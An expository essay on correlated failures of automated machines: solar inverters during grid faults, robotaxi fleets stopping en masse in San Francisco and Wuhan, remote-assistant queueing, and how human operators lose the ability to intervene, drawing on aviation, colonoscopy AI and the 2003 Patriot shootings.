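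The western grid withstood the loss, and its frequency recovered after about seven minutes. NERC was more worried about larger future losses. Its simulations showed that a single fault could lower the voltage enough to pause inverters with a combined output of about 7,200 MW. The local utility and grid operator identified eleven losses of this type between August 2016 and May 2017, four of them on the day of the Blue Cut fire.

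The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. These delays work because the distortion ends when the fault clears, while a real frequency problem would persist. In every case investigators timed, the fault cleared in less than 60 milliseconds. The low-voltage pauses were harder to remove. One manufacturer told NERC that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage.

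### After Blue Cut

On 9 October 2017, after the settings had been changed, another wildfire caused two short circuits near Los Angeles. Solar output fell by 682 MW after the first and 937 MW after the second. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and the western grid's reliability council, WECC, found that no inverter had disconnected over a misread frequency, so that repair had worked. But many inverters disconnected because of voltage spikes shorter than one cycle of the current, and others paused their output as before. Manufacturers had again treated limits in the standard, this time the voltage limits, as points at which an inverter must disconnect, so the plants shared this problem too.

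Losses on this scale have continued. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four in 2024, including one of 1,046 MW from 28 solar and wind units on 25 March. In each case, protective equipment had cleared the original fault normally. The pattern resembles Blue Cut, but the size of a loss does not prove that the units had the same settings.

The blackout in continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is weaker evidence, because ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes it to many interacting factors. These include oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how the parties regulated voltage, and such differences are almost the opposite of a uniform rule. Machines were certainly reacting to worsening conditions, since ENTSO-E (2026) describes fast voltage rises and a cascade of generators disconnecting.

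### Robot stampedes

*Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes* (Feldman, Dant and Lutters, 2018) contains the best-known account of this danger for road vehicles, a fictional wildfire that descends on Los Angeles in the summer of 2024. Police close a freeway, and the routing software sends thousands of driverless cars along a two-lane ridge road that the maps show as clear but that leads into the fire. The cars have not been trained to recognise flames, so they keep going, and three or four leave the road every second. Burning cars drop off the network without reporting what happened, and the software looks for another route only when the wrecks block the road.

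In this story, an outdated map misleads every car, a copied flaw in perception keeps them all from noticing the mistake, and identical route choices crowd them together. The cars in the two-road example receive a report of the jam they caused, even if it comes too late, but here no report arrives because the cars that could have sent it are gone.

Feldman and colleagues classify groups by how strongly their members influence one another. In the standalone pattern, each member finds its own way, which is risky for the individual but useful to the group, because the others can learn from what it discovers. In the flocking pattern, members respond to their neighbours, but loosely enough for the group to change direction. In the stampede pattern, members influence one another so strongly that the group moves as one body. Such a group works well in familiar conditions but adapts badly to change.

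Cars that follow the same traffic report fit the stampede pattern even if they never exchange messages, because the report links them. Grid frequency linked Germany's inverters in the same way. Cutting communication between machines would therefore not by itself make them independent.

The paper's remedy is to add a few different agents to the group. In the retold story, a few cars on the ridge road are a cheap, unreliable model. One of them breaks down in front of the fire and blocks the road, so the routing software diverts the others much earlier and saves hundreds of lives. Feldman and colleagues propose rules, similar to competition law, requiring a minimum number of independent systems in large applications such as transport. They accept that mixed fleets would be less efficient.

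The paper's evidence comes from simulations of how opinions spread through a population, which did not include cars, roads or fires. A few different agents could slow a stampede, redirect it or draw some members away, while changing the connections in the other direction could create one. The rescue in the story also depends on luck, because the unreliable car breaks down in the right place. If it had broken down on the only safe road out, it would have trapped everyone behind it. The paper makes a plausible case that variety can interrupt a mass reaction, but it does not estimate how much variety a real fleet would need or how many extra accidents the worse cars would cause.

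### Staggered thresholds and random delay

An operator can add variety to a fleet of identically built machines by giving them all the same program and changing one number in each copy, such as the point at which the machine reacts or the time it waits. The operator still has only one program to test and repair.

Germany did this with inverters that were too old to reduce their output gradually. The retrofit ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), gave inverters on the low-voltage network 16 possible cut-off points between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. Grid operators had to spread these values evenly across the affected capacity in each control area. If they had divided 9 GW equally among the 16 values, each step would have removed about 0.56 GW. A surplus of 2 GW would then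 disappear after about four steps, the frequency would stop rising, and most of the inverters would stay connected. VDE/FNN expected the group to behave almost as if each inverter had reduced its output gradually.

Gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped steady the frequency on some occasions, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*, which gives the solar industry's view.

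Staggered thresholds work when the signal changes gradually. If it jumps past all of them at once, the machines will still react together unless each waits a different length of time, which it can choose at random. The five-second delay introduced after Blue Cut was meant to let false readings pass, and it was the same for all the affected inverters. If the frequency really fell, they would all still disconnect together, five seconds later.

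Random delay is especially useful when machines restart. Suppose 9 GW of solar capacity has disconnected and every inverter restarts 60 seconds after the frequency recovers. The grid would gain 9 GW at once, and the frequency could shoot up again. If each inverter added a random wait of up to ten minutes, about 0.9 GW would return each minute. Germany's ordinance used a simpler method, giving its staggered inverters a fixed minimum wait of 30 seconds and each group a different restart frequency. ENTSO-E recommended that small plants wait between one and five minutes, then raise their output by no more than 20% of their maximum per minute.

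Both remedies slow the machines' response. In the ten-minute wait example, each solar installation loses five more minutes of output on average. In the two-road example, a car with a 10% chance of switching waits an average of ten rounds before leaving a road that stays slower. That delay may be acceptable for choosing a route, but not for a machine that must stop before it hits someone. The German cut-off also had a safety purpose, and raising it lets some inverters feed a disconnected local network at frequencies that would previously have shut them down.

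Mixed settings also make inverters' behavior harder to predict. If all inverters have the same setting, engineers can state exactly what one will do at 50.2 Hz. If the settings vary, they need to know how much capacity is set to each value and how quickly each type of inverter reacts. Döring and colleagues reported in 2018, after the retrofit, that the effect of the randomly spread cut-off points on the grid was still unclear, partly because nobody had specified the reaction times.

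Giving driverless cars different rules is safer for some decisions than for others. An operator could safely vary when cars change routes, return to their depots or send non-urgent requests for help. Varying how uncertain a car must be before it stops would keep the whole fleet from stopping at the same confusing junction, but only because some cars would drive on at a level of uncertainty that made others stop.

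## What happens when every machine stops or asks for help at once

A driverless car that cannot determine what to do can stop or request help from a person. Either precaution works well for one car, because traffic can usually get around it and an assistant is probably free to answer. When several hundred cars stop or request help at once, the stopped cars block the streets, even to the crews sent to move them, and the requests can overwhelm a staff sized for ordinary days. The cars also depend on the same servers and mobile networks to reach that staff, so one failure can leave many cars needing help and also keep their requests from getting through.

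### Cruise's lost servers

Late on the night of 28 June 2022, nearly 60 cars belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped on the streets of San Francisco over 90 minutes after losing contact with a company server. Marshall (2022) reconstructed the event from internal messages in the Wired article *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco*. As many as 20 of the cars blocked part of the city centre, some on pedestrian crossings. Elsewhere, stalled cars in front and behind boxed in two drivers and a bus for disabled passengers. One of the drivers escaped over the kerb of the median and estimated that the blockade lasted at least 15 minutes.

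Six weeks earlier, on 18 May, Cruise had a shorter but more complete outage, losing touch with its entire fleet for about 20 minutes. According to documents that Marshall saw, staff could not see where the cars were, talk to the passengers or use the system for guiding a stopped car to the side of the road.

A safety estimate that treats the two failures as independent would badly understate this danger. Suppose the cars stop in one hour out of 1,000 and remote assistance is unavailable equally often. Independent failures would coincide about once in 114 years, but if both happen whenever one shared server fails, they would coincide about every six weeks.

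The connection can also fail through no fault of the operator. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district, and the company said crowds at a music festival had overloaded the mobile network. The cars shared that network with everyone else in the city, so they were most likely to lose their connection when a crowd or disaster made the streets hardest to drive.

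### How many machines one person can serve

When the connection works, the limit is the number of people at the other end. Researchers who study the control of robots call the number of machines that one person can serve the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) set out the measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and it comes to

fan-out = (time a machine runs unaided ÷ time per intervention) + 1

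The added 1 is the machine that the person is helping. Suppose a car runs for 60 minutes on average before it needs help, and an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer. Dividing 60 by 0.5 gives 120, so one person can serve 121 cars. If each car needs help every ten minutes, the fan-out falls to 21.

This is a best case because it assumes that each request arrives just as the assistant finishes the previous one. If all 121 cars requested help at the same moment, the last car would wait an hour. Each car would still have made only about one request in that hour, so the average workload would look the same as before.

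In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the formula, including the time before an operator notices that a drone needs attention. They found that the formula without waiting time overestimates how many drones one person can handle.

### A queue for 800 cars

A hypothetical operator with 800 cars in a city and 20 remote assistants illustrates what happens when requests bunch together. Each request takes an assistant 30 seconds to answer, so one assistant can answer 120 an hour and all 20 can answer 2,400. A car stands still until it gets its answer and makes no other requests while it waits.

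On an ordinary day, each running car asks for help once an hour. The fleet makes about 800 requests an hour, a third of what the assistants can answer. Only about seven cars are stopped at any moment, and nearly all of them are already connected to an assistant.

Now the traffic signals fail, and each running car makes six requests an hour. With all 800 cars running, that would be 4,800 requests an hour, twice as many as the assistants can answer, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue make no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as it gets longer. Once only 400 cars are running, they make 2,400 requests an hour, and the assistants can just keep up.

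The other 400 cars are standing still. The assistants release 40 cars a minute, so each car is stopped for 400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes. It then drives for about 10 minutes on average before it needs help again.

The fleet reaches this state quickly. If every car is running when the signals fail, about 250 have stopped after ten minutes and about 350 after twenty. If a supervisor takes fifteen minutes to find out what is wrong, more than a third of the fleet will have stopped by then.

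| Requests per running car per hour | Assistants | Cars stopped | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 7 | about 30 seconds |
| 6 | 20 | about 400 | about 10 minutes |
| 3 | 20 | about 30 | under 1 minute |
| 6 | 40 | about 45 | under 1 minute |
| 12 | 20 | about 600 | about 15 minutes |

The third and fourth rows compare two remedies. Halving the requests reduces a fully running fleet's demand to the 2,400 requests that 20 assistants can answer. Doubling the staff raises capacity to the 4,800 that the fleet makes. Either remedy eliminates the ten-minute waits, but a short queue remains because requests arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others.

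Reducing requests leaves slightly fewer cars stopped than adding assistants does, because even a prompt answer keeps a car waiting for 30 seconds. The bigger difference is that a software update can halve the requests from a whole fleet, while few companies could find another 20 trained assistants on a Saturday afternoon. But the update also removes half of the human checks, some of which may have prevented mistakes.

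The last row allows for cars getting in one another's way. A stopped car can block a lane and leave the cars behind it in a situation they can't handle, so they request help too. If this doubled the requests again, three-quarters of the fleet would be stopped.

Monthly averages would hardly show any of this. Eight hours at six times the usual demand would raise the average for a 30-day month by less than 6%. An operator that sized its staff from the average would have far too few people during those eight hours.

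### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a failure in PG&E's electricity network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that confirmation requests spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars had to wait for answers on streets that were already overloaded.

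The figure of 7,000 must include many repeat crossings, because the city has far fewer junctions with signals. It is also too small to explain the backlog by itself, since the 20 assistants in the example could answer 7,000 requests in about three hours, even if every crossing had prompted one. The requests may have come within a short period, or each answer may have taken much longer than 30 seconds at a dark and crowded junction. Cars may also have made requests for other reasons, such as being blocked by another Waymo car. The company's account doesn't include how many requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many stalled, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations mattered most.

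Human drivers also had trouble. Police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals, which is probably right for the city as a whole. But unlike a Waymo car that has asked for help, a human driver at a dark signal does not have to wait for an answer from an office in another state.

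As the outage continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Central control made this possible, as it had with the flood limits, but it requires a working connection, so Cruise could not have done the same during its outage in May 2022.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and they caused no trouble in smaller power cuts. The precaution became harmful as the fleet grew, like the navigation rule that works for 50 cars but causes jams with several hundred. Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also promised to improve emergency planning with the city and to provide further training for fire and police crews.

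The queue example suggests that reducing the number of requests was a sensible first step. But the cars can learn of an outage only while connected, and the remedy is specific to power cuts. An earthquake might leave rubble in the road, broken signals and thousands of people on foot, and the cars might then request help with quite different problems.

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised this concern in Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). He argued that after a failure like this, regulators should demand proof that Waymo could cope with an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, who also worked on the drone study, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would help in a moderate surge. In the invented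 example, 20 extra people are just enough to handle six requests an hour, but the team would fall behind again at twelve.

### Why the cars blocked one another

Before Waymo had explained the jams, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggested several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He labelled them as speculation. The power cut might have disabled wireless communications, so that no help could reach the cars. Or the assistants might have reached the cars, but the driving software might have rejected every path they suggested. Extra staff would not help in that case, because the software makes the final decision.

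The explanation closest to Waymo's later account is poor management of the queue. Smith had noticed that driverless-car companies often have poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when they get more than their staff can handle. He argued that a poor system can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

Photographs from that Saturday showed some robotaxis blocking others, which Smith had also experienced. Suppose five cars stand in a row on a narrow street, and the front one needs an answer before any of them can move. If the assistants take requests in the order they arrive and the front car's arrives last, they will first answer four cars that cannot move. Those four may then request help again. An assistant who could see the whole street would answer the front car first, and that one answer might free all five.

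Smith suspects that operators find this difficult because their systems treat each car as independent. The hypothetical queue has the same weakness, since every answer in it releases a car. In a jam where half of the answers released nothing, 20 assistants would release only as many cars as 10 do in the example.

### What operators have disclosed

US Senator Edward Markey questioned several driverless-car companies about their remote workers. Waymo replied in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. About half of them worked in the Philippines and the rest in the United States.

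This works out to about 43 cars per assistant, close to the 40 in the invented example, so an assistant can give each car about 84 seconds an hour. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but Markey complained that the companies would not reveal how often their cars request help. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can work out how large a surge its staff could handle.

The company also told Markey that the delay on the connection between a car and an assistant was typically a quarter of a second or less. This figure measures how long a signal takes to travel and excludes the wait for a free assistant, which grew during the blackout.

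Cruise had been more open about the workload, though it gave its figures to the press. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reports that the cars were in contact with an assistant for about 3% of their driving time. At that rate, the fan-out formula gives 97 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 33 cars per person. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, about twice as many people as the average workload required. Twice the usual number of requests would have used up that margin, and the surge in the invented example is three times larger than that.

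When several cities share a single pool of assistants, a city with a surge in requests can draw on more than its own share of the staff. If signals fail in San Francisco, for example, assistants who usually work mostly with cars in Phoenix or Los Angeles can help, though cars in the other cities then wait longer for answers.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, from about 8:57 p.m., the emergency line in Wuhan received reports that Baidu's Apollo Go cars had stopped on the road and would not move, according to the police account in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (TechNode, 2026) describes cars in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing. Nobody has identified a blackout or any other outside event that could explain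 the stoppage.

A traffic officer said that 100 or more robotaxis stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The share of the fleet is much less certain, because estimates of Baidu's Wuhan fleet range from about 400 cars, in 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), to more than 1,000, in The Next Web. A hundred cars would be 25% of the smaller fleet and less than 10% of the larger one. Carscoops (2026) puts the number of stopped cars at around 200, which could be as much as half the fleet. Even then, many cars either kept running or were already parked when the fault began.

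Passengers could open the doors from the inside, but some did not dare to get out. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes how a Mr Lu's car stopped in the middle of an elevated road with lorries speeding past on both sides. The emergency button did not connect him to anyone, and his calls from the back-seat screen cut off each time. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder. He had no idea where he could walk to, so he stayed inside until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived after 11 p.m.

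Other passengers had very different experiences with the same support system. One reached an agent within about fifteen seconds of pressing the emergency button, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). His screen had shown that staff would arrive in five minutes, but after ten nobody had come, and the agent told him to get out. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. Such uneven access is typical of an overloaded telephone line, although a failing network could also explain it.

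The queue example leaves out calls from passengers. A fleet that stops with people on board needs remote assistants for the cars, telephone agents for the passengers, and crews on the road for the cars that can't move. Demand for all three peaks at the same moment. In Wuhan, the work that Apollo Go's staff could not handle fell to the police, who freed several of the passengers.

Police reported no injuries, although 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) mentions several rear-end collisions. Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. Rides returned in August, but only in outlying districts with simpler roads. In Caidian, one of those districts, users could place orders but waited a long time without any car accepting them, according to FintecDaily.

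### What stopped the cars in Wuhan

The only official finding is a preliminary one of "system failure", which the police issued within hours. That phrase could cover a broken server, a lost network, a software flaw or a mistaken command. On 2 April the city's transport bureau announced an investigation and promised to publish the results. By 23 July neither the government nor Baidu had given any details, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and Baidu still had not disclosed the cause in early September, according to FintecDaily.

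In the most specific unofficial account, Baidu's engineers caused the stoppage by ordering the cars to halt where they were and collect data. Carscoops attributes this account to one unnamed source. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* attributes it to a preliminary investigation, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, and adds that the final report was due by the end of May. The two articles may well trace back to the same source, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

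凤凰网 gives a different explanation but cites no source for it. It says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their programmed fallback stop. This fits what customer service told passengers, that the network had failed, but agents answering hundreds of calls may not have known the real reason. Industry insiders quoted by HK01 thought an unexpected event had set off a safety self-check. A lost connection could have been that event, but the insiders were guessing from outside the company.

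Mr Lu's car could drive itself to the shoulder after nearly two hours, so its motor, sensors and driving software were probably still working. This is slight evidence that the car stopped because of a command or an automatic rule rather than a breakdown, but it can't show whether the cause was a command or a rule.

How to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. If the cars lost contact with their servers, Wuhan was a larger version of Cruise's outage, and the weakness was that the cars could not reach a safe place by themselves. If engineers sent the command, the connection worked and carried one human mistake to a hundred or more cars. In that case, being able to drive safely without the servers might not help, since a car with that ability could still follow an order to stop in the fast lane.

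In August, Baidu updated the terms in its app to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks. Passengers accept these risks by ordering a ride, according to FintecDaily.

### Stopping in a live lane

The insiders quoted by HK01 defended the stoppage, saying the system was protecting its passengers. They compared it to the San Francisco blackout, when, they said, Waymo's cars stopped because the rules for fully driverless cars require it. Their defense has some merit, since a car whose software has failed a self-check is more dangerous moving than standing still, and nobody died in any of the three stoppages.

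But the rules leave open how safe the stopping place has to be. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, expects a level 4 car to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person who is ready to take over. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum level of safety for that condition. If a car awaiting remote assistance pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3. The classification matters to operators because they run their cars with nobody in the driver's seat, which is hard to justify if a car needs a person to get it out of traffic.

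A floor would be easier to meet on a street with parking spaces than on an elevated road without a shoulder, and some breakdowns leave a car unable to move at all. Some cars will therefore always stop in bad places, and someone has to fetch them. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews together. Cars may also have to wait a long time for a retrieval crew. If ten crews had gone out to Wuhan's 100 cars and needed 20 minutes for each, the last car would have been in the road for more than three hours, even without delays from the jam the cars had caused.

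## How human operators lose the ability to step in

Most plans for automated fleets rely on people to step in when the machines fail, as the police did in Wuhan. When a procedure does not fit the situation, someone has to notice and find another way, as one driver did by escaping over the kerb during Cruise's outage.

People also differ from one another, which is most useful when a problem is new. Suppose each of 20 remote assistants has a 10% chance of realising that a procedure no longer fits the situation. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 88%, compared with 10% if they all think alike. This only helps if the person who notices can convince the others or stop the procedure alone.

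Operators can lose the ability to step in while still at their desks. They may be out of practice, unaware of what the machine has been doing, too ready to trust its output, or unable to act.

### The practice that automation removes

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. It is mainly about plants that run continuous industrial processes. Their designers often regard people as unreliable and automate everything they can. The operator does whatever the designers could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. Operators therefore have to handle the rare, hard cases without the routine work that used to prepare them.

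Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct themselves, so the process swings around its target. This skill fades without use, and an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. If a reading looks strange, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

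Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

Robotaxi assistants fit this account only in part, since they get plenty of practice answering ordinary questions but little handling emergencies. Suppose a company employs 300 assistants and has two serious emergencies a year, each involving 20 of them. Each assistant would face one about every seven and a half years on average. If better software halved the number of emergencies, the average wait would grow to 15 years, and many assistants would leave the job without handling one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems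 may need the greatest investment in training.

### What airline pilots remember

Some skills last much longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

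The 16 pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. In one test they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. They went off course in one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five. With the automation on, they never went off course and missed the altitude once, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying without these aids.

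The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the navigation computer, so the pilots had to use radio beacons, which all of them had learned to use but none still practised. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still tune the beacons, but they made serious errors because they failed to check the chart, work out where the aircraft was and prepare for the next step.

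The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then caused three failures. In one, every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong. All 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but 15 still followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. In another, the pilot's own altimeter was wrong but the others worked. Five pilots did not compare the altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude.

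About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the navigation computer was working, and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the computer does. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it comes from 16 people and weaker navigators may be more inclined to daydream. The pilots had also not been tested earlier, so nobody can calculate how much skill they had lost.

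The pattern matches an older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested pilots who had not flown for four months. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of a flight. This is a problem for remote assistance, because an assistant mostly has to recognise what is wrong and choose what to do next.

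### Joining a situation halfway through

Even a well-practised operator needs to know what has been happening before stepping in. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An assistant who connects to a stopped robotaxi may have only seconds to understand the situation, and several other cars may be waiting for help.

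In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps to make decisions, then made the program fail. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working out a decision to passively processing the program's.

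If so, a machine that shares the work might be safer than one that does it all. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In some of the ten-minute trials, control switched entirely to the student three times, for a minute each time.

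The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They let the most boxes through when they did everything by hand, so people can stay involved without giving up automation. But ten-minute trials are too short to test whether skills fade. The few earlier studies of how the degree of automation affects people had somewhat mixed results, according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

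Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not notice the engine trouble until the autopilot failed. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it seconds before it would have hit the water. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

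Alarms help, but someone must notice when one fails. In Detroit in 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats in the wrong position. They had not checked the settings themselves, and the automatic warning they relied on did not sound. The plane crashed, killing all but one person on board.

### Doctors with and without AI

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

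*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 procedures. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist.

The study's main weakness is its observational design. It compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The doctors' work is also very different from remote assistance. A doctor using AI still guides the camera and watches the whole search, while a remote assistant may see nothing until a car sends a request for help.

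A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
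|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial could have missed a modest change, especially among the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

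Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after people go back to working alone. That would not help much during an outage, because assistants would lose tools they had been using that morning, which would put them in a position closer to that of the Polish doctors.

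### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the crews came to trust a machine that was wrong. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's inquiry into the shootings.

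A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. The Army's first instructions therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode.

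In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for Patriot crews to handle each step themselves. The Army came away with great confidence in the Patriot's automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then shortened the crews' training and filled the crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned against relying on this mode, and he made that case in an unpublished paper in 1992.

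In the first shooting, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any further launch, so they kept the batteries' launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode.

The second shooting began with radar interference, which produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F-18. The extra human check failed because the tactical director either did not know or did not remember that a launcher in automatic mode would fire once it was ready.

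Hawley argues that the crews did what their training had taught them. The Army had encouraged them to trust the system without question, and its board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Crews could qualify by performing procedures correctly, without learning to recognise when a procedure was wrong. A general described their working day as almost entirely boredom, followed by a minute of panic.

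Doubting a machine is hard even for a well-trained person. As Bainbridge pointed out, a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person can't repeat the calculation in time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If the two disagree, the person has a reason to believe the computer because of its record.

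After the shootings, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training much and still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

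Hawley had opposed routine use of the automatic mode for years, and two shootings are too few to show how much each cause contributed. But the second shooting is good evidence that a person in the chain of command is a weak safeguard if they don't clearly understand the machine. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### The power to act

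A person who correctly doubts the machine still needs a way to overrule it. The Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement. After the second shooting, the Air Force went to the other extreme and banned Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone could get that permission, so the ban made the Patriot effectively unusable.

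Human approval works only if there is time for it. Bainbridge argued that if a process can go several minutes without control, a person may have time to work out what is wrong and shut it down. If it fails within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If no reliable automatic response exists and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

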